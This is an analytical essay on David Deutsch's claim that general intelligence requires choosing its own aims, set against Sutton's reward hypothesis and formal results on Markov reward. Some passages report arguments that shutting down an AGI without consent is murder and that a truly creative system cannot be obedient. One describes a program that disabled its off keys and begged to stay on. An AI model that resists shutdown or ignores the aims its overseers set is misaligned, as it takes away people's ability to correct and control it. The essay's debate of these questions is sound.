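In *David Deutsch*, an interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Deutsch divides the argument into hardware and software. He says the brain is a universal computer, meaning it can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. People can add to both with technology. So no alien or AGI could have hardware that let it understand something people never could. People also have software that creates explanations, and Deutsch thinks other animals have nothing like it.

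He also thinks this program can reach ideas that natural selection can't. In Naval's *David Deutsch* (2023), he compares campfires with bombardier beetles, which squirt boiling liquid at their enemies. Squirting cold liquid is slightly useful and squirting warm liquid is more useful, so selection could improve the weapon in small steps. No species has evolved the ability to make a campfire, and a partly built one has no use. But a person can imagine the finished fire and work through many steps that would be useless on their own.

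Patel's counterexample was a cat that climbs onto a counter and jumps at a door handle, although it has never seen another cat do so. Deutsch replied that a sophisticated inherited program for jumping onto branches might also work on handles. This may be right, but he could say something similar about almost any clever animal. Patel also asked whether adults who can't add up a bank deposit slip could learn quantum computing. Deutsch said that, brain damage aside, they could if they wanted to enough and acquired the necessary background. This claim is also hard to test, because he could attribute any failure to a lack of desire or preparation.

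The appeal to extra memory is also weaker than it looks, because storing a proof on a computer doesn't make a person understand it. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) imagine someone reading ever harder Wikipedia articles until their memory is full. Once the reader has forgotten what a derivative is, an article on the chain rule makes less sense to them, however many articles they have already read. Deutsch would say that better technology could enlarge the reader's own memory, and nobody has shown that this is impossible.

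Even if people are universal explainers, they might not choose their own aims. A universal computer can run a program that pursues one aim forever, so Deutsch needs a separate argument that such a program could not explain everything.

### Why Deutsch rejects fixed objectives

Deutsch begins with the philosopher Karl Popper's idea that people form theories by guessing and then looking for errors, not by deriving them from observations. *David Deutsch on why we dont have AGI yet*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes an example in which he recalls seeing thousands of dates with years that began with 19. He was not surprised when years started to begin with 20, because he understood how calendars work.

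Imitation requires guesswork too. Suppose a child watches an adult cut a groove in a piece of wood and gather dry kindling. To copy this elsewhere with different wood, the child has to work out what the groove and the kindling are for. Deutsch argues that Bayesian updating can't explain this learning because it only uses evidence to adjust a person's confidence in ideas they already have.

Deutsch then applies the same account to aims. Popper held that no test could certify an idea as correct. Deutsch concludes that a thinker can't search for understanding by measuring each idea against a fixed standard, because the standard is also a guess and the thinker may need to improve it. He says that objectives are "ideas like any others", which people create and revise during the search.

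Finally, Deutsch thinks that any list of permitted ideas will eventually exclude one that a thinker needs, because nobody can foresee every idea. In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, he imagines asking someone in 1900 what knowledge would be needed to produce plentiful electricity in 2000. Nobody would have mentioned the properties of the uranium atom, and a machine built in 1900 that could not think about uranium would never have invented nuclear power.

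Deutsch's main example of a fixed objective is chess. The possible continuations from any position form a finite tree far too large for a computer to search in full. Deutsch says that every advance in chess programs since Alan Turing's 1948 design has come from confining the search more narrowly to branches likely to lead to checkmate or, failing that, a draw. A person can play to win, but can also pursue the most interesting line, aim for an amusing arrangement of pieces, invent another game or refuse to play. Chess programs play well partly because their designers have excluded such ideas.

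Deutsch therefore rejects a behaviourist account of values. In *Creative blocks*, the full version of the 2012 essay, he criticises the idea that values rewarded by experience come to dominate behaviour, while those punished disappear. He thinks that model suits most computer programs but is "hopeless for AGI". In 2019 he added that externally imposed rewards and punishments would be poison to a creative program if they dominated its decisions, as they are to creative thought in people.

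### Whether a fixed aim limits thought

In the dialogue with Deutsch, the psychologist Steven Pinker granted that a creative system might need unlimited access to knowledge, but asked why its goals also had to be unconstrained. A machine with the fixed aim of producing cheap electricity could consider using uranium, because doing so might serve that aim.

Deutsch replied that a creative machine would face conflicting goals. A machine in 1900, for example, would have to decide whether to work on steam engines, electrochemistry or solar power, and would need values to guide the decision. If it could not change those values, it would eventually stop making progress.

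This shows that the machine must be able to revise its intermediate aims, but not that it must revise its ultimate one. It could give up steam for uranium and still have electricity as its only ultimate aim. A reward-maximising agent likewise changes its intermediate aims when it learns what leads to reward.

He could give a better reply, which is that people often state an aim in terms of a theory that may be wrong. Suppose a medieval physician had built a machine to cure disease by balancing the patient's four humours. The machine could study anything, but if it discovered an antibiotic, it would evaluate the drug only by its effect on the humours. To do what the physician wanted, it would have to reject the aim as he had stated it. Anyone who writes down an objective for a long search runs this risk, because the search may show that the concepts used to state the objective are wrong.

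The reply is less effective against primary rewards. Relief from pain was rewarding before anyone had a theory of pain, and no discovery about nerves will make it meaningless. Deutsch has a good argument that people must be able to revise aims they have put into words, but his argument that no innate reward drives those revisions is much weaker.

Deutsch also concludes too quickly what a mind can think from how it acquired its abilities, and he tends to treat a reward used in training as if it were an objective that still directs the mind's search. A training reward changes a learner's dispositions, but the learner need not consult it afterwards or confine its thoughts to ideas that once earned reward. A child might learn to read because a parent praises each correct word, and then read a book arguing that praise is harmful. A chess engine that evaluates every branch by its chance of winning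 is different, because its objective still directs its search.

Evolution is the clearest example of the difference. Natural selection has a fixed criterion, fitness, and it produced people who can think about uranium and decide not to have children. One participant in the LessWrong discussion made a similar point, that evolution produced beings who can pass the Turing test without having that test as a goal. Deutsch accepts that evolution produced thinking. He considers whether engineers could make an AGI by evolving a population of simpler programs, and objects mainly that this would cause vast suffering and might produce a society that never improves. These objections are moral and practical, and do not show that selection by a fixed criterion must produce a mind with limited thoughts.

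### Prehistoric life by reward and punishment

Deutsch thinks that for most of the species' history people lived by reward and punishment rather than choosing their own aims, even though their brains were capable of much more.

Deutsch infers from the slow pace of early technology that creativity evolved because it helped people copy complex skills, such as making fire, from their elders. If creativity had evolved because innovation helped people, he argues, they should have made rapid progress as soon as they could think, since each invention makes others possible. Instead, technology changed very little for hundreds of thousands of years, and in a typical generation nobody benefited from any progress.

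Deutsch then has to explain why creative people invented so little. He thinks the ideas most likely to survive in their societies were those that people copied faithfully, and that faithful copying required adults to suppress new ideas in children. In his account, adults trained children so thoroughly that the children came to dread anything new. Everyone then had the same aspiration, to get rewards and avoid punishments. He says such people had in effect been "reduced to AIs".

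Little direct evidence supports this account, and Deutsch infers the oppression largely from the lack of progress it is supposed to explain. Progress might also have been slow because populations were small and scattered, so they had fewer inventors and lost skills when a few experts died. Deutsch agrees with the writer Matt Ridley that population matters, but denies that it has ever been the biggest factor, citing how much ancient Athens achieved compared with the rest of the world at the time. Athens is only one city, and it is weak evidence about groups of a few dozen foragers.

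If Deutsch is right about prehistory, his account supports nearly the strongest form of the shaping claim, which is part of the view he opposes. It implies that a history of reward and punishment can determine what people want for the rest of their lives, in nearly everyone and for thousands of generations. His own position would then be that people can escape such a history in an open society, where he says they choose their own rewards, "internal as well as external".

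Deutsch's account also weakens his case against training, because he holds that selection for faithful imitation produced a mind that could invent and do physics.

### Why some conjectures survive

A mind that guesses freely still has to keep some guesses and discard others. Fourmilab's review describes conjecture and criticism as variation and selection. Someone who thinks people are reward optimisers could accept this description and say that reward does the selecting. A thought would persist if it raised the thinker's estimate of future reward, for example by solving a puzzle or seeming likely to bring relief, and would fade if it led nowhere.

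Deutsch argues that a good scientific explanation is hard to vary. In *The Beginning of Infinity* he contrasts explaining winter by the tilt of the Earth's axis with the Greek myth that winter comes because the goddess Demeter is sad. A storyteller could replace Demeter with a different god, or her sadness with anger, and explain winter equally well. Nobody can change the tilt's direction or effects so freely, because the same geometry has to explain why the southern hemisphere has summer when the north has winter.

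Deutsch's criterion that good explanations are hard to vary helps explain why scientists prefer some theories, but not why anyone cares about having a good explanation. It also applies less easily to aims. The aim of climbing a particular mountain is easy to vary, since another mountain would often serve as well, yet people risk their lives to reach a particular summit.

Deutsch could add that people also criticise their standards of criticism. Someone who values simplicity in a theory may learn that simple theories have misled them in one field and give simplicity less weight there. But an innate preference, such as a dislike of confusion, could still influence how they revise every standard they can name. Deutsch has not ruled out such a preference. If something else gives a new aim its value, one can also ask where that thing gets its own value, and this regress is a problem for both Deutsch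 and his opponents.

Pinker raised genetic evidence that might seem relevant. Identical twins who grow up apart resemble each other in many traits, including political attitudes, so genes influence what people come to care about. Yet identical twins who grow up together differ considerably. Pinker said they correlate at only about 0.5 on many traits. Neither their genes nor obvious features of their home, such as the number of books, can explain the remaining differences.

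Deutsch attributes much of this remainder to creativity. He might say, for example, that twins differ because one decided autonomy mattered more to him than praise. Pinker suggested chance events in brain development, and thought that tiny differences might also grow as two people worked through the same problem. The correlations are consistent with both explanations, and with a third, that the twins had different histories of reward. Twin studies can therefore show that genes and a shared home don't fully explain how people differ, but they can't show that choice explains the rest.

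### What researchers mean by open-endedness

Researchers who study open-endedness in AI and culture have developed definitions that do not depend on Deutsch's account of aims. Hughes and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, give the most exact one. They imagine a system that produces a series of items, and an observer who studies them and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting item T after seeing the first t items. The system is novel if, for every t and every later T, some still later item T′ is harder to predict:

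E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

It is learnable if seeing more items always helps, so that for any t′ between t and T,

E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

E is an average over chance. A system is open-ended for that observer if both conditions hold.

Suppose an engineering student has seen ten designs from an aircraft company and tries to predict later ones. In this invented example, her error is 4 for the twentieth design and 6 for the thirtieth, so the designs are becoming harder to predict. After she has seen fifteen designs, her error for the twentieth falls to 3, so she is learning from them. If both patterns continue, the company is open-ended for her. Hughes and colleagues note that a mouse would learn nothing from such designs and that an alien who knew far more about flight might find nothing new in them.

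The two conditions exclude systems that are merely random. An observer soon learns that a television showing static is random, and after that, later pictures are no harder to predict than earlier ones. If someone keeps switching the television to unrelated channels, each change may surprise the observer, but the earlier channels don't help predict the next one.

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, counts as open-ended under this definition. As training continued, it produced strategies that human experts did not expect. People improved by studying them, and AlphaGo then found new strategies that beat them again. Yet its objective was always to win at Go. It could not have decided to play chess or to stop, and Deutsch would not regard it as a thinker.

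The definition also allows for systems that are open-ended only for a while. Hughes and colleagues described AdA, an agent that learned to solve tasks in a simulated world with 25 billion possible variations. It kept gaining abilities that a human observer would find new, but the novelty began to level off after about a month of training. In 2024 they considered the large models behind chatbots general but not yet open-ended. They cited Deutsch and argued that a superhuman system would have to create, refute and refine its own explanations by interacting with a source of evidence. They did not say it would have to choose its own ultimate aims.

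Morgan and Feldman apply the term to whole cultures. They considered seven possible explanations for what makes human culture special, including how people pass it on and the fact that they do not generate new variations at random. They settled on the unlimited range of things that can vary. The Conversation's *How are Humans Different From Other Animals?* explains that animal cultures affect a few important behaviours, such as courtship and feeding, while human cultures cover an expanding set that includes clothing, table manners and storytelling.

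Even people who care only about reward could produce endless novelty of this kind. A culture can also stagnate even when its members can choose new aims. In Deutsch's account of prehistory, every child could have invented new aims, but the culture hardly changed. This is consistent with Morgan and Feldman, who say that human culture need not stop but don't claim that it always advances quickly.

*Open-endedness in synthetic biology* mentions that some researchers describe open-ended processes as having no clearly defined objective, which is closer to Deutsch's usage. Their standard example is natural evolution, but evolution doesn't choose aims either.

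### Creativity and moral status

Deutsch concludes from his account of thinking that an AGI would be a person with rights. In an abridged version of the 2012 essay on the Oxford Martin School website (2012), he defines people by their ability to create new explanations, whatever they are made of, and says an AGI would have this ability. He argues that switching off the computer it was running on without its consent would be murder, or at least false imprisonment, and that forcing it to work on tasks it had not chosen would be slavery.

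Deutsch acknowledges that this would create difficult legal problems. A programmer could copy an AGI onto many computers at once, and it is unclear whether identical copies would be one person or several, or how many votes they should have. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought such programs would be nearly impossible to punish because they could restore themselves from backups. Deutsch replied that a copy needs hardware to run on and that a court could fine a criminal AGI by taking some of its resources. He also denies that people obey the law and keep promises mainly because they fear punishment, since he thinks that view denies that they are moral agents.

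Deutsch therefore compares making an AGI to raising a child, and thinks society should protect itself by giving AGIs full rights and membership in its culture. Otherwise, he most fears a slave revolt. He told Pinker that at most about one child in 100 million grows up to be a serious danger to society. This rough guess concerns children, who share human brains and the social feelings that evolution gave them. If those feelings help make upbringing work, the same methods might fail with an AGI that lacks them. Deutsch can reply that values are ideas and that any universal explainer can learn them, but an AGI might understand a value without adopting it.

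Pinker objected that a system might deserve moral concern only if it can feel. He was willing to call ChatGPT creative after reading its poem about electrons, but saw no reason to think that shutting it down was murder. Deutsch agreed about shutting it down but denied that ChatGPT was creative. He thinks that a true AGI would necessarily have feelings, because the brain does nothing but computation and another computer could do the same computation. He argues that if surgeons replaced a person's neurons with chips one at a time, the person would not notice. Pinker answered that the person's experience could fade even if an outside observer noticed nothing, and he doubts that anyone could settle the matter.

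If Deutsch is right that creativity and feeling always occur together in AGIs, creativity would be a reliable sign of an AGI's moral status, but it might not be the reason for it. A dog in pain seems to have a moral claim on people, although Deutsch thinks dogs create no explanations. He accepts that there are reasons to protect beings he doesn't count as people. People with severe brain damage are a harder case, because his definition would exclude them from personhood if they can no longer create explanations, yet hardly anyone thinks it would be acceptable to enslave them.

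Pinker also asked why an artificial system would mind serving people if its designers had given it no wish for independence. Slave owners falsely claimed that their slaves were content, but Pinker thinks the claim could be true of a machine. Deutsch replied that such a machine would not be general, because a creative system can't also be obedient. His reply depends entirely on his argument that a general thinker can't have a fixed aim. If that argument fails, a machine could be fully creative about medicine and have no interest in freedom, and the comparison with slavery would be much less clear.

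### Mathematics and research by trained systems

In 2012 Deutsch wrote that the field of AGI had made no progress in six decades. In 2019 he predicted that, to make a thinking program, engineers would have to stop defining a testable objective and training a program to meet it. In 2023 he told Naval that AI was improving, if anything, in the opposite direction from AGI, because a better chess engine examines fewer possibilities for each move. Patel pointed out that newer game-playing systems start from an almost blank neural network. Deutsch thought such methods might work in chess but not in the economy, where most value comes from new knowledge. He said that only an AGI could have had the idea that people would want smartphones.

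Developers have kept training models on testable objectives, and the models have since become very good at mathematics. FrontierMath is a set of difficult problems maintained by the research organisation Epoch AI. When its hardest tier appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of that tier and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch now considers the tier too easy to distinguish between the best models.

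These scores are strong evidence that training on objectives can produce mathematical ability across many topics, but weaker evidence that it can produce new knowledge, because people chose the problems and needed a way to mark the answers. A sceptic can say the model combined methods from its training data.

New theorems would be harder to dismiss. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts produced by a model it has not released. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. OpenAI warns that the rest may contain errors. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), the collection includes a claimed proof of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, for one special class of objects. That result did not go through the standard procedure.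 Mathematicians will have to examine the manuscripts before anyone can say how many are correct, new and interesting. Even when Lean accepts a proof, a person must check that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim.

If many of the results hold up, they will count against one of Deutsch's arguments. In a passage quoted in the LessWrong discussion, he imagines asking for a program that explains dark matter. He argues that a programmer couldn't list the acceptable explanations without having already created them, and concludes that no specification of outputs will do. But a proof checker applies fixed rules rather than consulting a list of theorems, so it can accept a proof that nobody had thought of. Years earlier, some participants in the discussion had similarly argued that a program could generate hypotheses and test them against existing data. Others answered that there are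 far too many possible hypotheses for this to be practical, and that calling creativity "search" explains little. That was a fair objection to random guessing, but trained models don't guess at random.

Deutsch could answer that a checker confirms that a theorem is true but doesn't show that it is important or explain anything. He also argued in *The Beginning of Infinity* that no test of behaviour can identify an AGI. His reason, as *AGI and the Beginning of Infinity* reports it, is that an observer can't tell how much of the knowledge in a program's answers came from its input and how much the program created. This difficulty is serious for models trained on much of what people have written, but less so when a model correctly proves an open problem, because at least the complete proof was not in its input.

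Research outside mathematics is a different kind of test because it often has no checker. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ended in much the same way. This fits Deutsch's view that good research needs more than the ability to meet a stated objective. However, the evidence comes from only two papers, and the judges had answered the same questions themselves, so they may have favoured their own approach. A model that fails at such work in July 2026 might also be less skilled than the authors, in which case further training on objectives could close the gap.

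People supplied the problems in the research study and on FrontierMath, but Deutsch now puts more weight on the choice of problem. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked him whether he would be convinced that a future model, GPT-8, was generally intelligent if it solved quantum gravity and could explain why it had chosen that problem and how it had found the solution. Deutsch said that he would. He thinks human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations", and that people show they are general intelligences by telling the story of how they chose theirs.

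The test separates the ability to solve problems from the ability to choose them, which scores in mathematics combine. A model that solved quantum gravity because an engineer told it to would have shown enormous skill without having chosen anything. But a model's explanation of its choice would be poor evidence by itself. Physicists have written many accounts of why quantum gravity matters, and a model trained on them could produce a persuasive one whatever had led it to the problem. It might also have chosen the problem because it expected the choice to score well. Deutsch's own doubts about behavioural tests also apply to this one.

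Deutsch's chess example suggests a better test. He told Naval that he would begin to take a program seriously if its programmers had told it to play chess and it said it preferred draughts, a game nobody had mentioned to it. He once wrote a program that disabled the keys for switching it off and begged the user to leave it on, but he does not count that as disobedience because he had programmed it to do so. A convincing case would need an aim that the model's designers had neither requested nor rewarded, and that the model kept even when this lowered its score but changed when given a good reason. Few people could be shown to pass a test this strict, because nobody has a complete record of what rewarded them.

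## Whether any goal can be written as a reward, 2004 to 2025

Deutsch thinks any fixed objective would eventually exclude an idea that a thinker needs. Richard Sutton, who developed temporal-difference learning with Andrew Barto, sees much less of a problem. His reward hypothesis, which Taha dates to 2004 in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, is that one can think of "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" as maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. If he is right, wanting to win at chess, wanting to be a good friend and wanting to understand gravity differ only in what produces the number.

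Sutton's hypothesis is about how to describe goals. Matuschak's *Rich Sutton* summarises a note in which Sutton asked whether a thermostat is trying to achieve a goal. Sutton followed Daniel Dennett in answering that a system has a goal when treating it as having one helps an observer understand what it does. On this reading, the reward hypothesis is close to the fit claim and leaves open what, if anything, the agent cares about. It could still be false, because some goals may not be describable as a sum of rewards.

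### From one reward to many abilities

Sutton co-wrote *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities, such as perception, language and social skill, all serve to maximise an agent's reward in its environment. The reward hypothesis holds that rewards can express every goal, but this bolder hypothesis is about which abilities an agent acquires by pursuing a single goal.

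Silver and colleagues' first example is a squirrel whose reward is being less hungry. To get much of this reward, the squirrel has to recognise good nuts, handle them, plan where to hide them, remember the hiding places and mislead other squirrels about them. All these abilities serve the same reward, so there is no need to suppose that the squirrel has separate goals of seeing well and remembering well. Silver and colleagues think this also explains why an ability exists. For example, an animal learns to tell crocodiles from logs because a mistake could kill it.

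Silver and colleagues' second example is a kitchen robot whose reward measures cleanliness, perhaps through an occasional human inspection. The robot has to distinguish clean utensils from dirty ones and remember where they are. It would also do better if it could predict messes by following conversations and persuade young children to make less mess. Silver and colleagues suspect that the choice of reward hardly matters. For example, an agent that got +1 for every round pebble it collected might study tides, invent new tools and found a pebble company.

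The argument has two steps. First, getting a lot of reward in a rich environment requires many abilities. Second, an agent that really maximises reward must have whatever abilities its environment requires. The second step is true almost by definition, but it doesn't show that any learner could maximise reward. Silver and colleagues therefore also conjecture that powerful agents learning by trial and error in complex environments will develop these abilities in practice. In a conversation published by AIhub, Sutton called a similar summary of his view "not unfair".

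Silver and colleagues' main evidence is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go from a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 until the game ended. It became very good at both openings and endgames without being given separate goals for them. They admit that Go is far simpler than the natural world, and they don't guarantee that an agent could learn from a practical amount of experience.

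They also accept that a newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has had any chance to learn how. In their account, evolution supplies this knowledge, possibly driven by a reward signal such as reproductive success. Trial-and-error learning from a different, internal reward may then help a baby's brain develop into an adult's. This is reasonable, but it means reward could be "enough" for human intelligence even if the rewards in a person's own life explained little of it.

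### Three objections

The cognitive scientist Herbert Roitblat objected in 2021 that the claim is too vague to test. If an agent never learns language, a defender can say that its environment was too simple, that its reward didn't require language, or that its learning method was too weak. Silver and colleagues did rule out the trivial reading, that a designer can encode any behaviour by rewarding exactly that behaviour, such as each grammatical sentence. They said they meant that abilities would arise without separate rewards. But they didn't specify how rich an environment must be, or what failure would count against the claim. The claim is more useful when someone names the reward, the learner and the environment in advance, as DeepMind in effect did with Go.

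Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, argues that maximising reward does not explain knowledge, perception or language, and thinks the idea overlaps heavily with radical behaviourism. Silver and colleagues had acknowledged that the reward view of language goes back to Skinner, but said that reinforcement learning differs from behaviourism because it lets an agent construct and use internal states. This difference is real and would allow for Tolman's rats and their maps, but it does not answer Chomsky's charge that a reinforcer identified only afterwards explains nothing. A researcher can measure a squirrel's hunger before it looks for nuts, but it is much less clear what to measure in someone who writes poems and shows them to no one.

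Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in 2022 that a single number is not enough. Animals have several drives, they argued, and an agent with a separate reward for each objective can adapt more easily when its priorities change. Some priorities also can't be turned into a weighted sum. A father might want more money but refuse any risk to his child, however much he was offered.

Silver and colleagues had already noted that one reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives. This works for a person who would trade some of one objective for enough of another, but not for the father, if he means what he says.

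### A goal that no simple reward captures

In the standard setting, rewards are Markov, meaning that the reward for a step depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that no Markov reward can express some simple tasks. Their main example has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are those that take different actions in the two states.

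Suppose a father can take one child out on Saturday and one on Sunday, and wants to treat his children, Mia and Leo, equally. He doesn't mind who goes first. Let M₁ and L₁ be his rewards for taking Mia or Leo on Saturday, and M₂ and L₂ the corresponding rewards for Sunday. As before, γ discounts the later reward.

| Saturday | Sunday | Total reward | Total with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | Leo | M₁ + γL₂ | γ |
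| Leo | Mia | L₁ + γM₂ | γ |
| Mia | Mia | M₁ + γM₂ | 0 |
| Leo | Leo | L₁ + γL₂ | 0 |

For both fair weekends to beat both unfair ones, the rewards must satisfy, among other things,

M₁ + γL₂ > M₁ + γM₂

L₁ + γM₂ > L₁ + γL₂

Adding the two inequalities gives

M₁ + L₁ + γ(L₂ + M₂) > M₁ + L₁ + γ(M₂ + L₂)

The two sides are the same number, so no choice of rewards can work. The father cares about how his two choices are related, but each reward depends on only one day.

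The difficulty disappears if the state on Sunday includes a record of who went out on Saturday. The father can then get a reward of 1 for taking the child who stayed at home and 0 for everything else. Both fair weekends now total γ and both unfair ones total 0, as the last column shows.

Such tasks are not especially rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 at a time, in small environments that mostly had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward function. They also found an efficient algorithm that constructs a suitable reward function or determines that none exists. In a shorter version, *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, they suggest using the algorithm to detect when the state description omits something the task requires.

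*Reward machines*, a more general way to add memory, change their internal state when certain events happen and use that state to determine the reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) gives the example of an agent that must find equipment, then gold or platinum, and then a marketplace. It gets a reward of 1 for arriving with gold and 1.1 for arriving with platinum, but nothing if it did the steps in the wrong order. *Reward Machines* (2020) notes that reward machines still can't express every reward that depends on history, such as one that requires counting how often the agent has reached a state.

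The weekend example is not a serious problem for the theory that people maximise reward, because people remember what they did yesterday. But the theory loses content if reward can depend on anything a person has ever done. The reward for each step could then be the amount by which that step improved the person's whole history, by their own standards. These improvements add up to the value of the complete history, so a reward function exists for almost any coherent goal. To predict what people will do, a theorist has to say which events people's reward circuits respond to and how much of the past those circuits record.

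Abel and colleagues' other example, in which two policies differ only in a state the agent never reaches, has no such easy solution, because the two policies always earn the same reward. Someone might want to be the kind of person who would stand by a friend in a disaster, even if no disaster ever comes. This seems to fit Nozick's view that people care about being a certain sort of person. A defender of the reward hypothesis could say that loyalty also shows in everyday thoughts and feelings, which can earn reward. That may be true of most loyal people, but the reward would then be for the thoughts and feelings, and someone could have them and still abandon a friend in a disaster.

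### Five conditions

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what a goal must be like for a Markov reward to express it. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including gambles over histories. They assume that only histories matter, which excludes goals about what one would do in a disaster that never comes. A suitable reward function then exists if and only if the preferences meet five conditions:

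- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same chance of some third outcome does not change which one the agent prefers.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
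- Temporal indifference: adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a discount that depends only on that step.

The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility. Bowling and colleagues added the fifth. If u is the value of a history, and t·A means step t followed by history A, it requires

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

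Under all five conditions, the value of step t followed by history h is u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h), where r(t) is the reward for the step and γ(t) is a discount between 0 and 1. This is the usual discounted sum, except that the discount can vary from step to step. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) gives a stricter version of the fifth condition for a fixed discount.

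The father who wants to be fair breaks the fifth condition. He prefers a Sunday with Leo after a Saturday with Mia, and a Sunday with Mia after a Saturday with Leo. A discount can shrink or remove a difference in value, but can't reverse it. A strong dislike of uneven income also breaks the condition, because someone may want a good year after a bad one but not after a good one. In both cases, a fuller description of the state solves the problem. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) had earlier used a similar condition, that preferences be "memoryless", so that a shared past never changes which future is better.

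Memory does not help with goals that break the other conditions. Completeness fails if someone neither prefers one of two options nor is indifferent between them, and the philosopher Ruth Chang has questioned whether people can always compare values such as justice and mercy. A father who refuses to risk his child's life for any amount of money breaks continuity, because to him no gamble that includes the child's death is as good as staying poor and keeping the child safe. He might still drive the child across town to save a few pounds, which suggests he does accept some very small risks.

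People often break independence. In a pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second pair is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options, so independence requires anyone who prefers the certain $1 million to prefer the 11% chance of $1 million too.

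Bowling and colleagues reply that irrational behaviour does not show that a person's goals are irrational, since people can pursue a goal badly. This is fair when the person would agree that they made a mistake. But Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which people disagreed about the rational answer to Allais's problem, and some changed their minds after hearing arguments. If a person thinks it over and still prefers the certain million in one choice and the riskier gamble in the other, calling this a mistake assumes the condition in dispute.

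The theorem also clarifies the dispute with Vamplew and colleagues. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) showed that several reward signals together can pick out any set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases. In the weekend example, one signal could count Mia's outings and another Leo's, and the father could require at least one of each. Bowling and colleagues point out that this extra power always comes from breaking at least one of the five conditions. So Vamplew and colleagues are right about some goals, which leaves the question of whether people have such goals or only describe their goals that way. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) calls the reward hypothesis one of the dogmas that have shaped the field.

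### Why a fitted reward may not be what an agent pursues

Even if a person's goals meet all five conditions, the reward function that expresses them need not be what motivates the person. For example, one can describe a thermostat as losing a point for every degree the room is away from 20, and its switching will fit that description fairly well, even though the thermostat contains no record of points.

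The reward function is not unique either. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell studied inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of inferring a reward function from behaviour. They noted that many reward functions usually fit the same policy, even leaving aside constant ones, and looked for one under which the observed policy beat the alternatives by a wide margin. This gives a more useful answer, but the preference for a wide margin comes from the researcher, and the person observed may not share it.

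In 1999 Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell had described another kind of ambiguity. The same policies remain optimal if γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) is added to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ (phi) is any function that assigns a number to each state. Over a whole life, all the added terms cancel except the starting state's, which no choice can affect.

The parent at the sickbed could have either of two such reward functions. The first gives a positive reward only for the child's recovery in the morning. The second also gives 4.5 when the fever breaks at midnight and takes away 5 in the second half of the night. With γ at 0.9, the later loss is worth −4.5 at midnight, so the two changes cancel. A parent who plans perfectly would make the same choices under both, so an observer could not tell from those choices whether the fever's breaking was itself rewarding. The event claim depends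 on this kind of difference. A record of how the parent learned might help tell the two apart, because an earlier reward is usually easier to learn from.

Both results assume that the person acts optimally. Armstrong and Mindermann showed with their contrived planners that, without this assumption, every reward function fits every behaviour. They also consider an assistant that must act for someone without knowing that person's reward function. Whatever the assistant does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible loss.

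Ordinary biases make this a practical problem. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for chocolate and wine. To infer how much someone likes chocolate, a researcher has to know how much the digits distorted the price that person would pay, and the distortion was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. But Armstrong and Mindermann think people must already share the necessary assumptions, because they judge what others want every day and often agree.

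If a reward function fits an agent's behaviour, that alone is weak evidence that the agent pursues reward. Turner makes a related point about agents trained with reward. Other evidence can help, such as brain recordings or experiments that change only the reward.

### Sutton on experience and imitation

In April 2025 David Silver and Sutton argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that AI had relied too heavily on human data. They expected the most capable future systems to learn mainly from their own experience over long periods. They said rewards should come largely from measurable effects in the world, such as a person's heart rate or exam results, rather than from a human expert's guess about whether an action looks good.

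Silver and Sutton allowed for goals that need more than one measurement. If a user asked for help getting fitter, a neural network could combine measurements of heart rate, sleep and exercise into one number, and the user's feedback would adjust how the network combined them. This partly answers Deutsch's worry that a stated objective may rest on a mistake, because the system can revise its objective. But the user's satisfaction still guides the revisions, so the system does not choose its ultimate aim.

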